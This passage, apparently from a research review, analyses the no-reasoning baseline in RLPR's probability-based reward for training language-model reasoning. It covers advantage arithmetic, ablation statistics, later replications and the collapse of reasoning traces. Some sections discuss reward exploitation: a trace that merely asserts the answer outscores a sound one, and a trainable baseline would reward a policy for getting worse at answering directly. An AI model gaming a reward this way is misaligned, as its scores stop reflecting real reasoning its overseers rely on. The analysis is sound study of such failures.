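The subtraction can also act through the filter that discards questions whose rewards vary too little. Yu and colleagues base the filter's threshold on a moving average of the standard deviations during training, and they set a parameter $\beta$ to 0.5 for Qwen models, 0.9 for Llama and 1.0 for Gemma. Presumably $\beta$ multiplies the moving average, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and using these values directly as thresholds would discard almost every question.

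The effect on the update depends on whether the filter uses $r$ or $\hat r$. The paper mentions only the standard deviation of reward values between 0 and 1, which could describe either. Suppose the average standard deviation is 0.12 and $\beta$ is 0.5, giving a threshold of 0.06. The group in the table has a raw standard deviation of 0.156, so a filter on $r$ keeps it whatever the baseline is. With $b$ at 0.69, the trace that gained 0.01 over the baseline then gets its full-size advantage. With $b$ at 0.80, the group takes up a place in the batch but contributes nothing to the update.

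A filter on $\hat r$ would behave quite differently. The standard deviation falls to 0.122 with a baseline of 0.40, to 0.004 with 0.69 and to 0 with 0.80, so the filter would discard the last two groups. In that case, the subtraction helps to choose which questions the policy trains on. It tends to remove those that the policy answers about as well without reasoning, and the filter also stops most of the stretching of tiny gains. (The threshold would shift too, since the limit can only shrink the spread of a group, and smaller spreads lower the moving average.)

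The subtraction could also change the update if the training program gives malformed responses a fixed reward of 0, because the cancellation requires subtracting $b$ from every rollout in the group. If a malformed response replaces the weakest rollout in the example and $b$ is 0.20, the raw rewards are 0, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, and the debiased ones are 0, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. The GRPO advantage of the malformed response rises from −1.51 to −1.28, and that of the weakest well-formed one falls from −0.15 to −0.47. The subtraction then weakens the pressure to follow the format and widens the differences in advantage among the well-formed responses. Yu and colleagues don't say what reward a malformed response receives.

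### Which algorithm RLPR used

All of this depends on how RLPR turns rewards into advantages, and its documentation is not quite conclusive. The gradient formula in the paper multiplies $\hat r$ directly by the gradient of the response's log-probability, without subtracting a group mean, but according to the appendix, the experiments use GRPO by default. A table of settings lists the same batch size, number of updates and filter setting for the ablation and the main Qwen run, but no advantage estimator for either. In the instructions for their public code, Yu and colleagues name the training library veRL as the codebase and point to one script per model family, but they specify neither the estimator nor the reward that the filter uses.

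GRPO is by far the most likely reading, and the gradient formula is probably the textbook form that papers give before adding such details. But the appendix gives the learning rate as $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in one place and $10^{-6}$ in another, so a default stated there is weaker evidence than the code that ran.

If the ablation used GRPO, the whole benefit of the subtraction came from the limit at zero, the filter, rewards that didn't have $b$ subtracted, or chance variation between runs. If the runs followed the formula exactly as printed, the raw rewards in the example would push the model towards all four traces, with weights from 0.30 to 0.70. Debiased rewards with $b$ at 0.40 would push it towards only the best two, with weights of 0.10 and 0.30. That would be a substantial change, but no trace would ever receive a negative weight.

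### Comparing with the whole batch

Subtracting the baseline has a much larger effect in training methods that compare each reward with the mean of the whole batch instead of the mean for its own question. For example, suppose a batch has two questions with two rollouts each. Question A is easy to answer without reasoning ($b = 0.90$), and question B is hard ($b = 0.05$). The batch mean is 0.61 for the raw rewards and 0.135 for the debiased ones.

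| Rollout | Raw reward | Raw advantage | Debiased reward | Debiased advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.90 | +0.29 | 0 | −0.135 |
| A, second | 0.94 | +0.33 | 0.04 | −0.095 |
| B, first | 0.10 | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.085 |
| B, second | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.45 | +0.315 |

The update changes sign for three of the four rollouts. With raw rewards, it reinforces a trace on question A that contributed nothing and discourages the trace on question B that raised the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.50. Debiased rewards reverse both effects, as one would expect from Yu and colleagues' argument.

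The subtraction changes the update less than the signs suggest. Each raw advantage is the sum of an offset shared by all of a question's rollouts, +0.31 for A and −0.31 for B, and a difference between those rollouts, ±0.02 for A and ±0.20 for B. The subtraction changes the offsets to −0.115 and +0.115 but leaves the differences alone. The offsets average out over many samples, by the same identity as before, so the expected direction of training stays the same. With only two rollouts per question, though, they add a lot of noise. The subtraction reduces the variance they contribute to about a seventh, because that variance grows with the square of the offset.

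Comparing each rollout with its own group works even better because it removes the offsets completely, leaving advantages of −0.02 and +0.02 for question A and −0.20 and +0.20 for question B. By contrast, using debiased rewards with a batch mean gives the second trace on question A a negative advantage even though it improved on the baseline. The no-reasoning score is therefore most useful when there is no group to compare with, for example when memory limits training to one rollout per question.

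### Differences and log ratios

RLPR measures improvement as a difference in probability. One could also use the log-probability gain, $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. The two measures can differ widely, even for a single token.

| Change in probability | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.609 |
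| 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.043 |

The difference is the same for both changes, since each adds four correct answers per hundred samples. The log ratio is about 37 times as large for the first change, because it measures how many times more probable the answer has become. It would be even larger, at 2.3, for an increase from 0.0001 to 0.001, although that increase adds fewer than one correct answer per thousand samples.

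Both the difference and the log ratio have a lower maximum when the baseline $b$ is high, but the log ratio's maximum varies much more. If $b$ is 0.8, the difference can be at most 0.2 and the log ratio at most 0.22. If $b$ is 0.01, these limits become 0.99 and 4.6. The log ratio therefore concentrates a batch's rewards on questions where the answer started out very unlikely. Some of these are the questions on which reasoning helps most. Others have an oddly worded reference answer, and a trace can multiply its tiny probability while still leaving the policy very unlikely to produce it. However, the log ratio still provides a signal when probabilities are so small that the differences between them are close to zero.

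Without a limit at zero, subtracting $\log b$ from every log-probability cancels in a group-relative advantage, just as subtracting $b$ does, so it doesn't change the GRPO update. The only choice left is whether to compare rollouts on $r$ or on $\log r$, which affects hedging and improbable tokens in the same way with or without the baseline.

### Training the answer tokens directly

VeriFree's gradient has a second term, which trains the policy to write the reference answer, and there the free subtraction breaks down. In the term for the trace, the policy sampled $z$, so a shared number in the coefficient averages to zero. In the answer term, nobody sampled $y^*$. It is the same string every time, and its gradient always points towards making that string more likely. Subtracting $b$ from the coefficient would take away

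$$b\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

which in general isn't zero. It is a supervised training signal for the correct answer.

Using $r - b$ as the coefficient would reverse that signal for some traces. For a one-token answer with $b = 0.40$, the four rollouts with probabilities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70 would get answer-term coefficients of −0.10, −0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The update would train the policy to make the correct answer less likely given the first two traces. Setting negative coefficients to zero avoids this reversal, but the coefficients would then add up to only 0.40, compared with 1.85 without the subtraction.

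Zhou and colleagues therefore apply their leave-one-out baseline only to the trace term. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) does the same for a family of objectives that runs from ordinary reinforcement learning towards supervised training. Its proof that the baseline adds no bias relies on the sampled traces being independent and covers only the coefficient on the trace term. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show that with a log-probability reward, the answer term has a coefficient of exactly 1, so a no-reasoning baseline that the program treats as a constant does not belong in that term.

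The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates which methods train on the reference answer and which train on the sampled answer. RLPR trains on the sampled answer, so its baseline averages out of the expected update for the answer tokens as well.

### If the baseline could be trained

The derivations so far treat $b$ as a fixed number during each update. It comes from the policy's own parameters, however, and a programmer could let the gradient run through it, deliberately or by accident. The objective would then be the average of $r$ minus $b$, and its gradient would contain the term

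$$-\nabla_\theta b$$

The term that this subtraction adds to the update trains the policy to become worse at answering without reasoning. If the policy scores 0.70 with a reasoning trace and 0.40 without one, its gain is 0.30. If the score without a trace falls to 0.10, the gain doubles to 0.60, even though the score with a trace is still 0.70.

A log-probability gain creates a much stronger incentive to lower the probability of the direct answer, because the logarithm has no lower bound. For a one-token answer, raising the probability after the trace from 0.70 to 1 adds only 0.36 to the gain. Cutting the probability of the direct answer from 0.40 to 0.004 adds 4.6, so almost all of the available gain would come from getting worse at answering directly.

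RLPR avoids this incentive because its published gradient treats $\hat r$ as a constant. Since the sampled trace has no influence on $b$, the update never credits a trace for a low baseline. But the baseline can still drift, because training on traces also changes the parameters that produce direct answers. If direct answering gets worse, the average debiased reward rises without any improvement in reasoning, and fewer rollouts fall below the limit. If direct answering improves, the average can fall even while the policy gets better in every way. A rise in $\hat r$ during training is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning without plots of $r$ and $b$. RLP, a method that rewards reasoning during training on ordinary text, takes its baseline from a slowly updated copy of the model.

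### Exploits that differ between rollouts

Each question has one no-reasoning score, so subtracting it doesn't change the difference in reward between two rollouts of that question. In the handshake example, the correct calculation scored 0.85 and the bare assertion 0.98. If the no-reasoning score is 0.10, the debiased rewards are 0.75 and 0.88. The assertion's reward is still 0.13 higher, and its advantage is the same as before.

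The same holds for every reward that never decreases as $r$ increases, however it uses $b$. This includes differences, log ratios and limits at zero. A limit at zero can make two traces tie but can't reverse their order. With $b$ at 0.90, for instance, it leaves the sound calculation with 0 and the assertion, which exploits the reward, with 0.08. These rewards also fail to correct the percentage example, in which the wording favoured an incorrect trace. To rank such traces correctly, a method needs information that differs between rollouts, such as a check of the sampled answer or a baseline calculated separately for each trace.

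Yang and colleagues make a related point about RLPR. They write, without elaborating, that the subtraction controls for an association with the baseline but "does not identify a causal effect of the trace". Whether this is right depends on what the effect of a trace means. In a narrow sense, the difference $r - b$ before the limit is applied is causal. The training program runs the same policy on the same question and reference answer twice, once with the trace and once without, so the presence of the trace accounts for the change in score.

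A gain over the no-reasoning score doesn't necessarily come from the reasoning. A trace also supplies vocabulary, sets a format and may state the answer outright, and its presence makes the input look normal. RLPR's main training prompt tells the model to think first and answer afterwards, so the policy would seldom produce an answer directly after the question. The reference answer's probability may be low there for that reason alone. Suppose the policy scores 0.30 with no trace, 0.45 after a fluent but irrelevant trace and 0.60 after a sound one. Under RLPR, the sound trace's gain is 0.30, but the irrelevant trace also gains 0.15.

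## Direct tests of the subtraction

Yu and colleagues tested their reward by comparing its scores for a fixed set of responses with human judgements, and by retraining the model with parts of the method removed. The comparison gave the more striking numbers, but it can't detect any effect of the subtraction. The direct evidence for the subtraction is a single retraining run without it, which scored 2 to 3 points lower on two benchmarks.

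### Ranking existing responses

For the scoring test, Yu and colleagues took questions from WebInstruct, which covers many subjects, and DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. A publicly released reasoning model wrote eight responses to each question, and annotators marked each response correct or incorrect. The test used 50 questions from each dataset, drawn at random from those with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

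The measure was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one question, this is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in which the correct response has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct responses score 0.82, 0.64 and 0.35, and five incorrect ones score 0.58, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15. The correct response scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs, since 0.35 is below both 0.58 and 0.41, so the AUC is 13/15, or 0.87. Random scores would give an average AUC of 0.5.

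| Reward | Scoring model | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | none | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Trained verifier | its own 1.5B model | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Sequence likelihood | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mean token probability | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mean token probability | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mean token probability | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A rule-based checker gives only 0 or 1, so every correct response it rejects ties with the incorrect ones, which lowers its AUC. If it never accepts a wrong answer, its AUC is $(1 + \text{recall})/2$, and 0.61 means it recognised only about 22% of the correct responses. The mean token probability can still rank the correct responses that the checker rejects above the incorrect ones, which is an advantage on questions with wordy answers.

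Yu and colleagues give no error bars. If the AUC varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 50 questions has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.03. The gap between 0.61 and 0.90 is far too large to be chance, but the differences between model sizes could easily be. In mathematics, sequence likelihood did about as well as the mean with the same small model, and the difference between them could also easily be chance, although Yu and colleagues write that the mean consistently did better in both domains.

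Decoding entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The reward's rank correlation with it averaged 0.059, about as weak as the −0.060 average for response length. In both cases, moderate correlations in opposite directions on individual questions could have canceled out in the average.

The subtraction lowers all eight scores for a question by the same amount, so the AUC and the rank correlations would be the same without it.

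The limit at zero can change the AUC, often for the worse. With $b$ at 0.40, the correct response that scored 0.35 drops to 0 and ties with three incorrect responses that had scored lower, so the AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.77. The AUC falls whenever the raw reward does better than chance at ranking the responses that score below the baseline. Yu and colleagues report AUCs for the probability reward, but not separately for the debiased one.

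If responses were pooled across questions, subtracting the baseline could correct ranking errors between questions. Suppose question A has a baseline of 0.70, a correct response scoring 0.90 and an incorrect one scoring 0.75. Question B has a baseline of 0.10, a correct response scoring 0.50 and an incorrect one scoring 0.20. The raw reward ranks the responses correctly within each question, but it puts the incorrect response to A above the correct response to B, so its AUC across both questions is 0.75. The debiased rewards are 0.20 and 0.05 for A and 0.40 and 0.10 for B, which raises the AUC to 1.

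On real data, subtracting $b$ could have the opposite effect, because questions with high baselines may also be the ones models usually get right. The subtraction would then remove useful evidence, as the PMI correction did on ARC Easy. Even a better pooled ranking would mainly help training methods that compare rewards across questions, which GRPO doesn't do.

### Retraining without the subtraction

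The retraining runs started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues cut WebInstruct from 231,833 questions to 77,687. They removed mathematics, history and school-level material, had GPT-4.1-mini rate how much reasoning each remaining question needed, and dropped questions with low ratings, including those that only ask for a fact. A model can often answer such questions directly, so this filtering probably removed many questions with high baselines before the subtraction was applied. The subtraction might matter more on unfiltered data.

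They report the ablation on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems in mathematics and science, and on Minerva, which they class as a mathematics benchmark. Each score is the average of two passes through the questions. The table also includes the untrained model and the rival methods from their main comparison.

| Training | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 41.4 | 37.6 |
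| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| RLPR with the raw reward $r$ | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| RLPR without the filter on reward spread | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| RLPR with sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| VeriFree | 47.6 | 49.0 |

Without the subtraction, RLPR keeps most of its improvement over the untrained model, gaining 11.3 points instead of 14.0 on TheoremQA and 16.5 instead of 18.9 on Minerva. But it no longer clearly beats training with the rule-based checker, scoring 0.5 points higher on TheoremQA and 0.8 lower on Minerva. Removing the filter instead leaves RLPR only 0.3 and 0.2 points ahead. If these drops are real, RLPR needs both components for a clear lead over rule-based training on these two benchmarks.

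Replacing the mean with sequence likelihood (the product of token probabilities) does much more harm, and that run finished below the untrained model on both benchmarks. The product does not always fail this badly, since VeriFree also uses it and gains 6.2 and 11.4 points over the untrained model. But VeriFree trains only on short answers and adds a term that teaches the policy to write the reference answer.

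The likelihood run also gives reason to doubt that the scoring test reliably predicts training results. On general questions, sequence likelihood ranked responses better than the trained verifier, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.69. But training on likelihood lowered the TheoremQA score to 33.5, while General Reasoner, the method that trains with that verifier, reached 52.1. The comparison isn't exact, because a 0.5-billion-parameter model computed the likelihoods in the scoring test. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that accuracy on fixed responses predicts the direction of training only roughly. In one study they cite, a verifier far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

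### How much of the drop could be chance

TheoremQA has 747 questions here, because Yu and colleagues removed 53 of the original 800 that involve images. They don't give the size of Minerva, but the standard set has 272. (The published scores don't quite fit that number. Two passes over 272 questions can give 56.4 or 56.6, but not 56.5, so they may have rounded each pass first or used a slightly different set.)

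A question affects the difference between two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. If this happens on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for one pass. A second pass reduces it by an amount that depends on how consistently each model answers. Yu and colleagues don't report $d$, so the table uses three assumed values.

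| Assumption | TheoremQA | Minerva | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree on 50%, as if unrelated; second pass adds nothing | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Models disagree on 30%; second pass adds nothing | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Models disagree on 20%; second pass halves the variance | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Reported drop without the subtraction | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Two models trained from the same base on the same data should agree fairly often, so the assumption in the first row is too pessimistic. The one in the last row is about as favourable as is reasonable. Under all three assumptions, the drop on Minerva is within 1.3 standard errors of zero. The drop is 1.0 to 2.3 standard errors on TheoremQA and 1.2 to 2.6 on both benchmarks together, and the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously is 2. The difference between these two trained models is more likely real than not, but the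 evidence is weak. The 21.9-point drop with sequence likelihood is more than eight standard errors even under the pessimistic assumption.

This analysis doesn't account for variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds would also end with different scores, and the ablation has only one score per benchmark for each setting, with no repeated runs. Yu and colleagues plot response length, format and entropy during training for the full method, but show no comparable curves for the run with the raw reward, so readers can't check their statement that the subtraction stabilises training. The raw-reward run could have been less stable throughout, or it could have had an unlucky final checkpoint.

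Results in this kind of training can depend heavily on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language-model judge as the reward in which training collapsed on five of ten seeds. That reward is more fragile than RLPR's, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much RLPR's results vary between seeds. Yu and colleagues report a more relevant result in their own paper. When they added the probability reward to a rule-based reward on mathematical training data, TheoremQA rose by 4.0 points and Minerva fell by 1.0. The two benchmarks may respond differently, but some of the difference could be random variation between runs.

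The choice of benchmarks may also have enlarged the drop. The ablation was run on TheoremQA and Minerva, where full RLPR leads the rule-based checker by 3.2 and 1.6 points, its largest leads on the seven benchmarks in the main comparison. On the other five, the difference ranges from −1.4 to 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues don't explain why they chose these two. If they chose them after seeing the main results, the full run's scores there probably include some good luck, and any second run would tend to score lower, whatever its reward.

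Tuning probably favours the full method too. Yu and colleagues chose the filter's strength and the number of updates per batch by testing different values. The ablation used the same settings as the main run, but the best filter strength may differ between the raw and debiased rewards.

### What the ablation changed at once

Replacing $\hat r$ with $r$ in the comparison run removed both the subtraction and the limit at zero. The filter may also have selected different questions. Since a shared baseline cancels under GRPO, the limit and the filter are the most likely sources of any real effect.

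Removing the filter lowers scores about as much as removing the subtraction. This could be because the subtraction works mainly by improving the filter, so that removing either one loses much the same benefit. But the two drops could also be independent, or both could be mostly noise. Yu and colleagues don't report a run with both components removed, which could help distinguish these explanations. If the two effects simply add, that run should score about 49.8 on TheoremQA and 52.7 on Minerva. If the subtraction works only through the filter, the scores should be close to 52.5 and 55.1, the same as when only the filter is removed.

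### Why the main comparison doesn't settle it

Across all seven benchmarks, full RLPR averages 53.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. The rule-based checker averages 52.6, General Reasoner 52.0, VeriFree 49.4 and the untrained model 40.9. With Llama3.1-8B, RLPR leads the rule-based checker by more, 42.3 to 38.5, and with Gemma2-2B it leads 26.0 to 25.3. These results support RLPR as a whole more strongly than the ablation supports any one part of it.

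RLPR and VeriFree differ in much more than the baseline. VeriFree has a product reward, short training answers and a supervised term, and it uses RLOO, whereas RLPR uses GRPO by default. Zhou and colleagues had published VeriFree results only for Qwen3, so Yu and colleagues had to run it on Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They tried two prompts and kept the one that worked better for VeriFree, which was fair because VeriFree is sensitive to its prompt. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, one of three prompts lowered VeriFree's score by 8.0 points, while RLPR's scores hardly changed.

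Rule-based training shares more of RLPR's setup, but it replaces the whole reward and filters questions differently. The rule-based run on Qwen discarded questions that all rollouts got right or all got wrong. That filter would have removed over 90% of the questions for Llama and Gemma, so their rule-based runs used no filter, while RLPR still filtered questions by reward spread. This difference may explain part of RLPR's larger lead on Llama.

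### Later work that reuses the method

No one seems to have published an independent experiment that varies only the subtraction. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, mentions RLPR's AUC figures but no replication of its ablation. A March 2026 copy of Yu and colleagues' code repository still cites the paper as a preprint, and no public peer review of it has been found. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained with a similar mean-probability reward, but they did so to compare forms of likelihood reward.

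*DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, though unintentionally. It uses RLPR's training data and most of its settings, and adds a diversity reward for answers that differ moderately from the reference. Its main table for Qwen repeats the published RLPR scores, so the table isn't new evidence. But the paper also includes a run trained without the diversity reward. As the formula is written, the reward in that run is the mean token probability with nothing subtracted.

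| Benchmark | RLPR, in the DARL comparison | DARL without its diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLogi, English logic puzzles | 31.9 | 42.35 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 59.1 | 67.68 |
| WritingBench, writing | 67.5 | 67.54 |

Huang and colleagues' formula omits the subtraction, but they compute their reward "following the approach used in RLPR", so their code may have kept it. If the code also omitted it, the raw reward did much better on two benchmarks and no worse on the third, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the two columns differ, and the RLPR model may have come from a different training run or a different version of the code. Still, two training methods that should be nearly the same ended 8 to 10 points apart on tasks unlike the training data. This makes a gap of 2 or 3 points from one pair of runs weaker evidence, even on benchmarks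 closer to the training data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also compared their method with RLPR in *Native Reasoning Models*. They trained Llama and Mistral models on 200,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and treated earlier methods as special cases of one framework, with RLPR as the version that averages token probabilities. The framework subtracts the score of an empty trace, sets negative results to zero and then normalises within the group, as RLPR does. Its variants differ in how they combine token probabilities, so comparing them tests only that choice, not the subtraction.

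Wang and colleagues attribute policy collapse to easy tokens, which they argue can dominate the mean, so that a trivial or empty trace still earns a good reward without helping on the hard tokens. This is true of the raw mean, but once the program subtracts the empty-trace score, an empty trace earns exactly 0 and any trace that improves the mean earns more. Their explanation therefore fits a run without the subtraction better than a run with it.

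### An experiment that would separate the parts

A first test would take little compute because it requires no training. Yu and colleagues have released their code, data and model weights, so other researchers could sample eight responses to each of a few thousand training questions and calculate both $r$ and $b$. The results would show how often a trace scores below the baseline, how many groups the limit changes, and which questions the filter discards when it uses $r$ and when it uses $\hat r$. If the limit affects only 2% of groups and the two filters agree almost everywhere, the subtraction could hardly account for a 2.7-point gain under GRPO. The test should use checkpoints from several stages of training, because traces probably fall below the baseline more often early on.

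If the limit or the filter turns out to matter, the next step is a set of training runs that change one thing at a time. All should use GRPO with the same data order and treatment of malformed responses.

| Run | Reward | Filter uses the spread of |
|---|---|---|
| A | $r$ | $r$ |
| B | $r - b$, with no limit | $r$ |
| C | $\max(0, r - b)$ | $r$ |
| D | $r$ | $\max(0, r - b)$ |
| E | $\max(0, r - b)$ | $\max(0, r - b)$ |
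| F | $\max(0, r - m)$, where $m$ is the group's median reward | $r$ |

Runs A and B should produce the same model apart from rounding. If they don't, the code is using the reward in a way the mathematics doesn't cover, for instance by giving malformed responses a fixed score. Comparing C with A isolates the limit, and comparing D with A isolates the effect on the filter. E combines the two. RLPR is the same as E if RLPR's filter uses the debiased reward, and the same as C if it uses the raw reward.

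F uses the group median as the cut-off to test whether the no-reasoning score has any special value in that role. The median also sets the weaker half of each group to zero, but it needs no extra model run and contains no information about how well the policy answers without reasoning. If F does as well as C, the benefit comes from ignoring differences between weak traces, and correcting for bias from the question and reference answer contributes little.

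Each run needs several seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true difference of 2.7 points four times out of five takes about five seeds per run, or 30 training runs in all. Huang and colleagues report that training in nearly the same setup took about 45 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 1,440 GPU-hours per seed and 43,000 in total. The smaller setup from Yu and colleagues' prompt test, with a 3-billion-parameter model and a batch of 128 questions, would take much less compute. But it uses one update per batch instead of four, so a final comparison of A and E should use the original settings and all seven benchmarks.

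## Training on likelihood without a no-reasoning baseline

If the no-reasoning score mostly cancels, training on plain likelihood should succeed and fail in much the same cases as training on a debiased reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested plain likelihood broadly, training two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on each of the main likelihood rewards. They used RLOO's leave-one-out mean but did not subtract a no-reasoning score. They prove in an appendix that a score shared by all traces averages out of the trace term. *NOVER* similarly omits a comparison with the no-reasoning perplexity because GRPO's normalisation already does much the same calculation. Its training program then converts perplexities to ranks within the group, which a shared baseline couldn't change either.

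### Short mathematical answers

Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers. The policy sampled 32 traces per question, and each result is an average over two seeds. For comparison, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models with a correctness reward, which required an exact match with the reference answer, and separately trained them to write the reference answer without reasoning. The likelihood runs trained the answer tokens as well as the trace, as VeriFree does, and had no filter on reward spread, so the run with the mean token probability differs from RLPR in more than the missing subtraction.

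Each cell below gives two accuracies in percent, the first for greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and the second for answers sampled in proportion to their probability.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
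| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Direct answers, no reasoning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

Under greedy decoding, the likelihood rewards beat the correctness reward in 11 of these 12 comparisons, but most of the leads are below 2 points, which is too small to establish with two seeds. With only four traces per question, log-probability fell behind the correctness reward in three of the four settings, and the mean token probability did so in two.

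The gap to direct answering is far larger. Qwen reached 57.4% on MATH when trained with the mean token probability as its reward, and 18.3% when trained to answer without reasoning. A plain likelihood reward can evidently teach useful reasoning without a baseline like RLPR's. The result also counts against wholesale exploitation of the reward on such questions, since the accuracies are for the models' own answers to test problems. It doesn't rule out exploitation on individual questions, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't test whether the traces derived their answers or merely asserted them.

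Sampling reverses the ranking. On MATH, the correctness-trained Qwen model loses half a point when it samples its answers, while the log-probability model loses almost 13. The earlier arithmetic on hedging would predict this, since a log-probability reward favours spreading probability over several candidates. The spread doesn't show under greedy decoding, which only needs the right answer to be the most likely one. Qwen's perplexity on the MATH reference answers is also consistent with hedging, at 1.55 after log-probability training and 8.25 after correctness training.

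The 10-point loss with the mean token probability is harder to explain, since this reward doesn't encourage hedging on one-token answers. Part of the explanation may be that it scores tokens separately. If every token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding gets the whole answer right, but sampling does so only 59% of the time. The product of the token probabilities would also be 0.59, so the policy could still gain 0.41 in reward by becoming surer, compared with 0.1 under the mean.

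### Long answers and vanishing traces

The other two datasets have answers that no simple program can check. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains about as many everyday instructions, most with long replies. On both, the policy sampled four traces per question, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how probable the reference text was on held-out examples. They didn't grade any proofs the models wrote. The table gives the results for Qwen on proofs. The trace lengths include about five formatting tokens, so a length of 5 means an empty trace.

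| Training | Log-probability per token | Trace length |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.184 | 226 |
| Sequence probability | −1.186 | 225 |
| Mean token probability | −1.022 | 10 |
| Log-probability | −1.017 | 5 |
| Direct answers, no reasoning | −1.017 | 5 |

The model learned nothing when rewarded with sequence probability, as expected for long answers. At a log-probability of −1.18 per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of around $10^{-154}$. The other two rewards did raise the likelihood of the reference proofs, but only to the level of training without reasoning, and the reasoning traces nearly disappeared during training. Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9 under both rewards.

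The collapse did not depend on the logarithm, since mean token probability, the reward RLPR uses, removed the traces almost as completely. On Alpaca, even sequence probability shortened Qwen's traces from 84 tokens to 17, though it improved likelihood far less than the other rewards did.

Collapse also occurs with ordinary outcome rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports it on tasks where the model has to predict a subjective label. Answering immediately received at least as much reward as reasoning first, and the average length fell sharply after about 70 training steps.

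### Why short traces scored higher

To find out why the traces got shorter, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 questions from a dataset, and correlated trace length with the log-probability of the reference answer. The correlation was slightly positive but close to zero when they pooled all the proof questions, and clearly negative on average within single questions. A group-relative method compares only traces of the same question, so the negative correlation steadily pushed the model towards shorter traces early in training.

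On MATH, the correlation with log-probability was also negative, and the traces shortened at first but grew back. With plain probability on MATH, the within-question correlation was slightly positive and the traces did not shorten early on. So the sign of this correlation predicts whether traces shorten at first in all three cases, but not whether they grow back.

They also observed that, before training, the reference answer was more probable straight after the question than after a trace the model had written, so the traces started out below the no-reasoning baseline. One reason could be that the models weren't used to writing a proof after a trace. To test this, they sampled traces from the initial model and trained it to write the reference proofs after them, without training the traces themselves. When they then applied the likelihood rewards to this "warm-start" model, trace length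 settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the collapse in length. The perplexity still only matched that of the model trained without reasoning, so the traces were still not useful.

Two blunter remedies did worse: a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, and a penalty for each token by which a trace fell short of a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens. The per-token penalty roughly offset the reward the policy had gained per token removed in the first 40 steps. Both remedies kept the traces longer but made the reference proofs less probable.

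Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't fully explain why reasoning failed to help, but they offer two hypotheses. The first is that good long traces take longer to learn because a single reward is spread over many tokens, making it hard to tell which ones mattered. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the early dip occurs with log-probability but not with sequence probability, and that it suggests forcing traces to stay long should have helped.

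A result from other researchers makes the first hypothesis somewhat more plausible. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on two sets of difficult questions, the probability of the reference answer separated correct from incorrect traces less well as traces grew longer. The variance of the rewards within a group also shrank. RLPR's filter removes low-variance groups only after the policy has used compute to generate them.

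Kao and colleagues also offer a proof that such rewards must converge, but it is weaker support than their measurements. The proof assumes that nearly all of the difference between the scores of two equally long traces vanishes, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also starts from an approximation for text that the model generates, whereas a training program inserts the reference answer.

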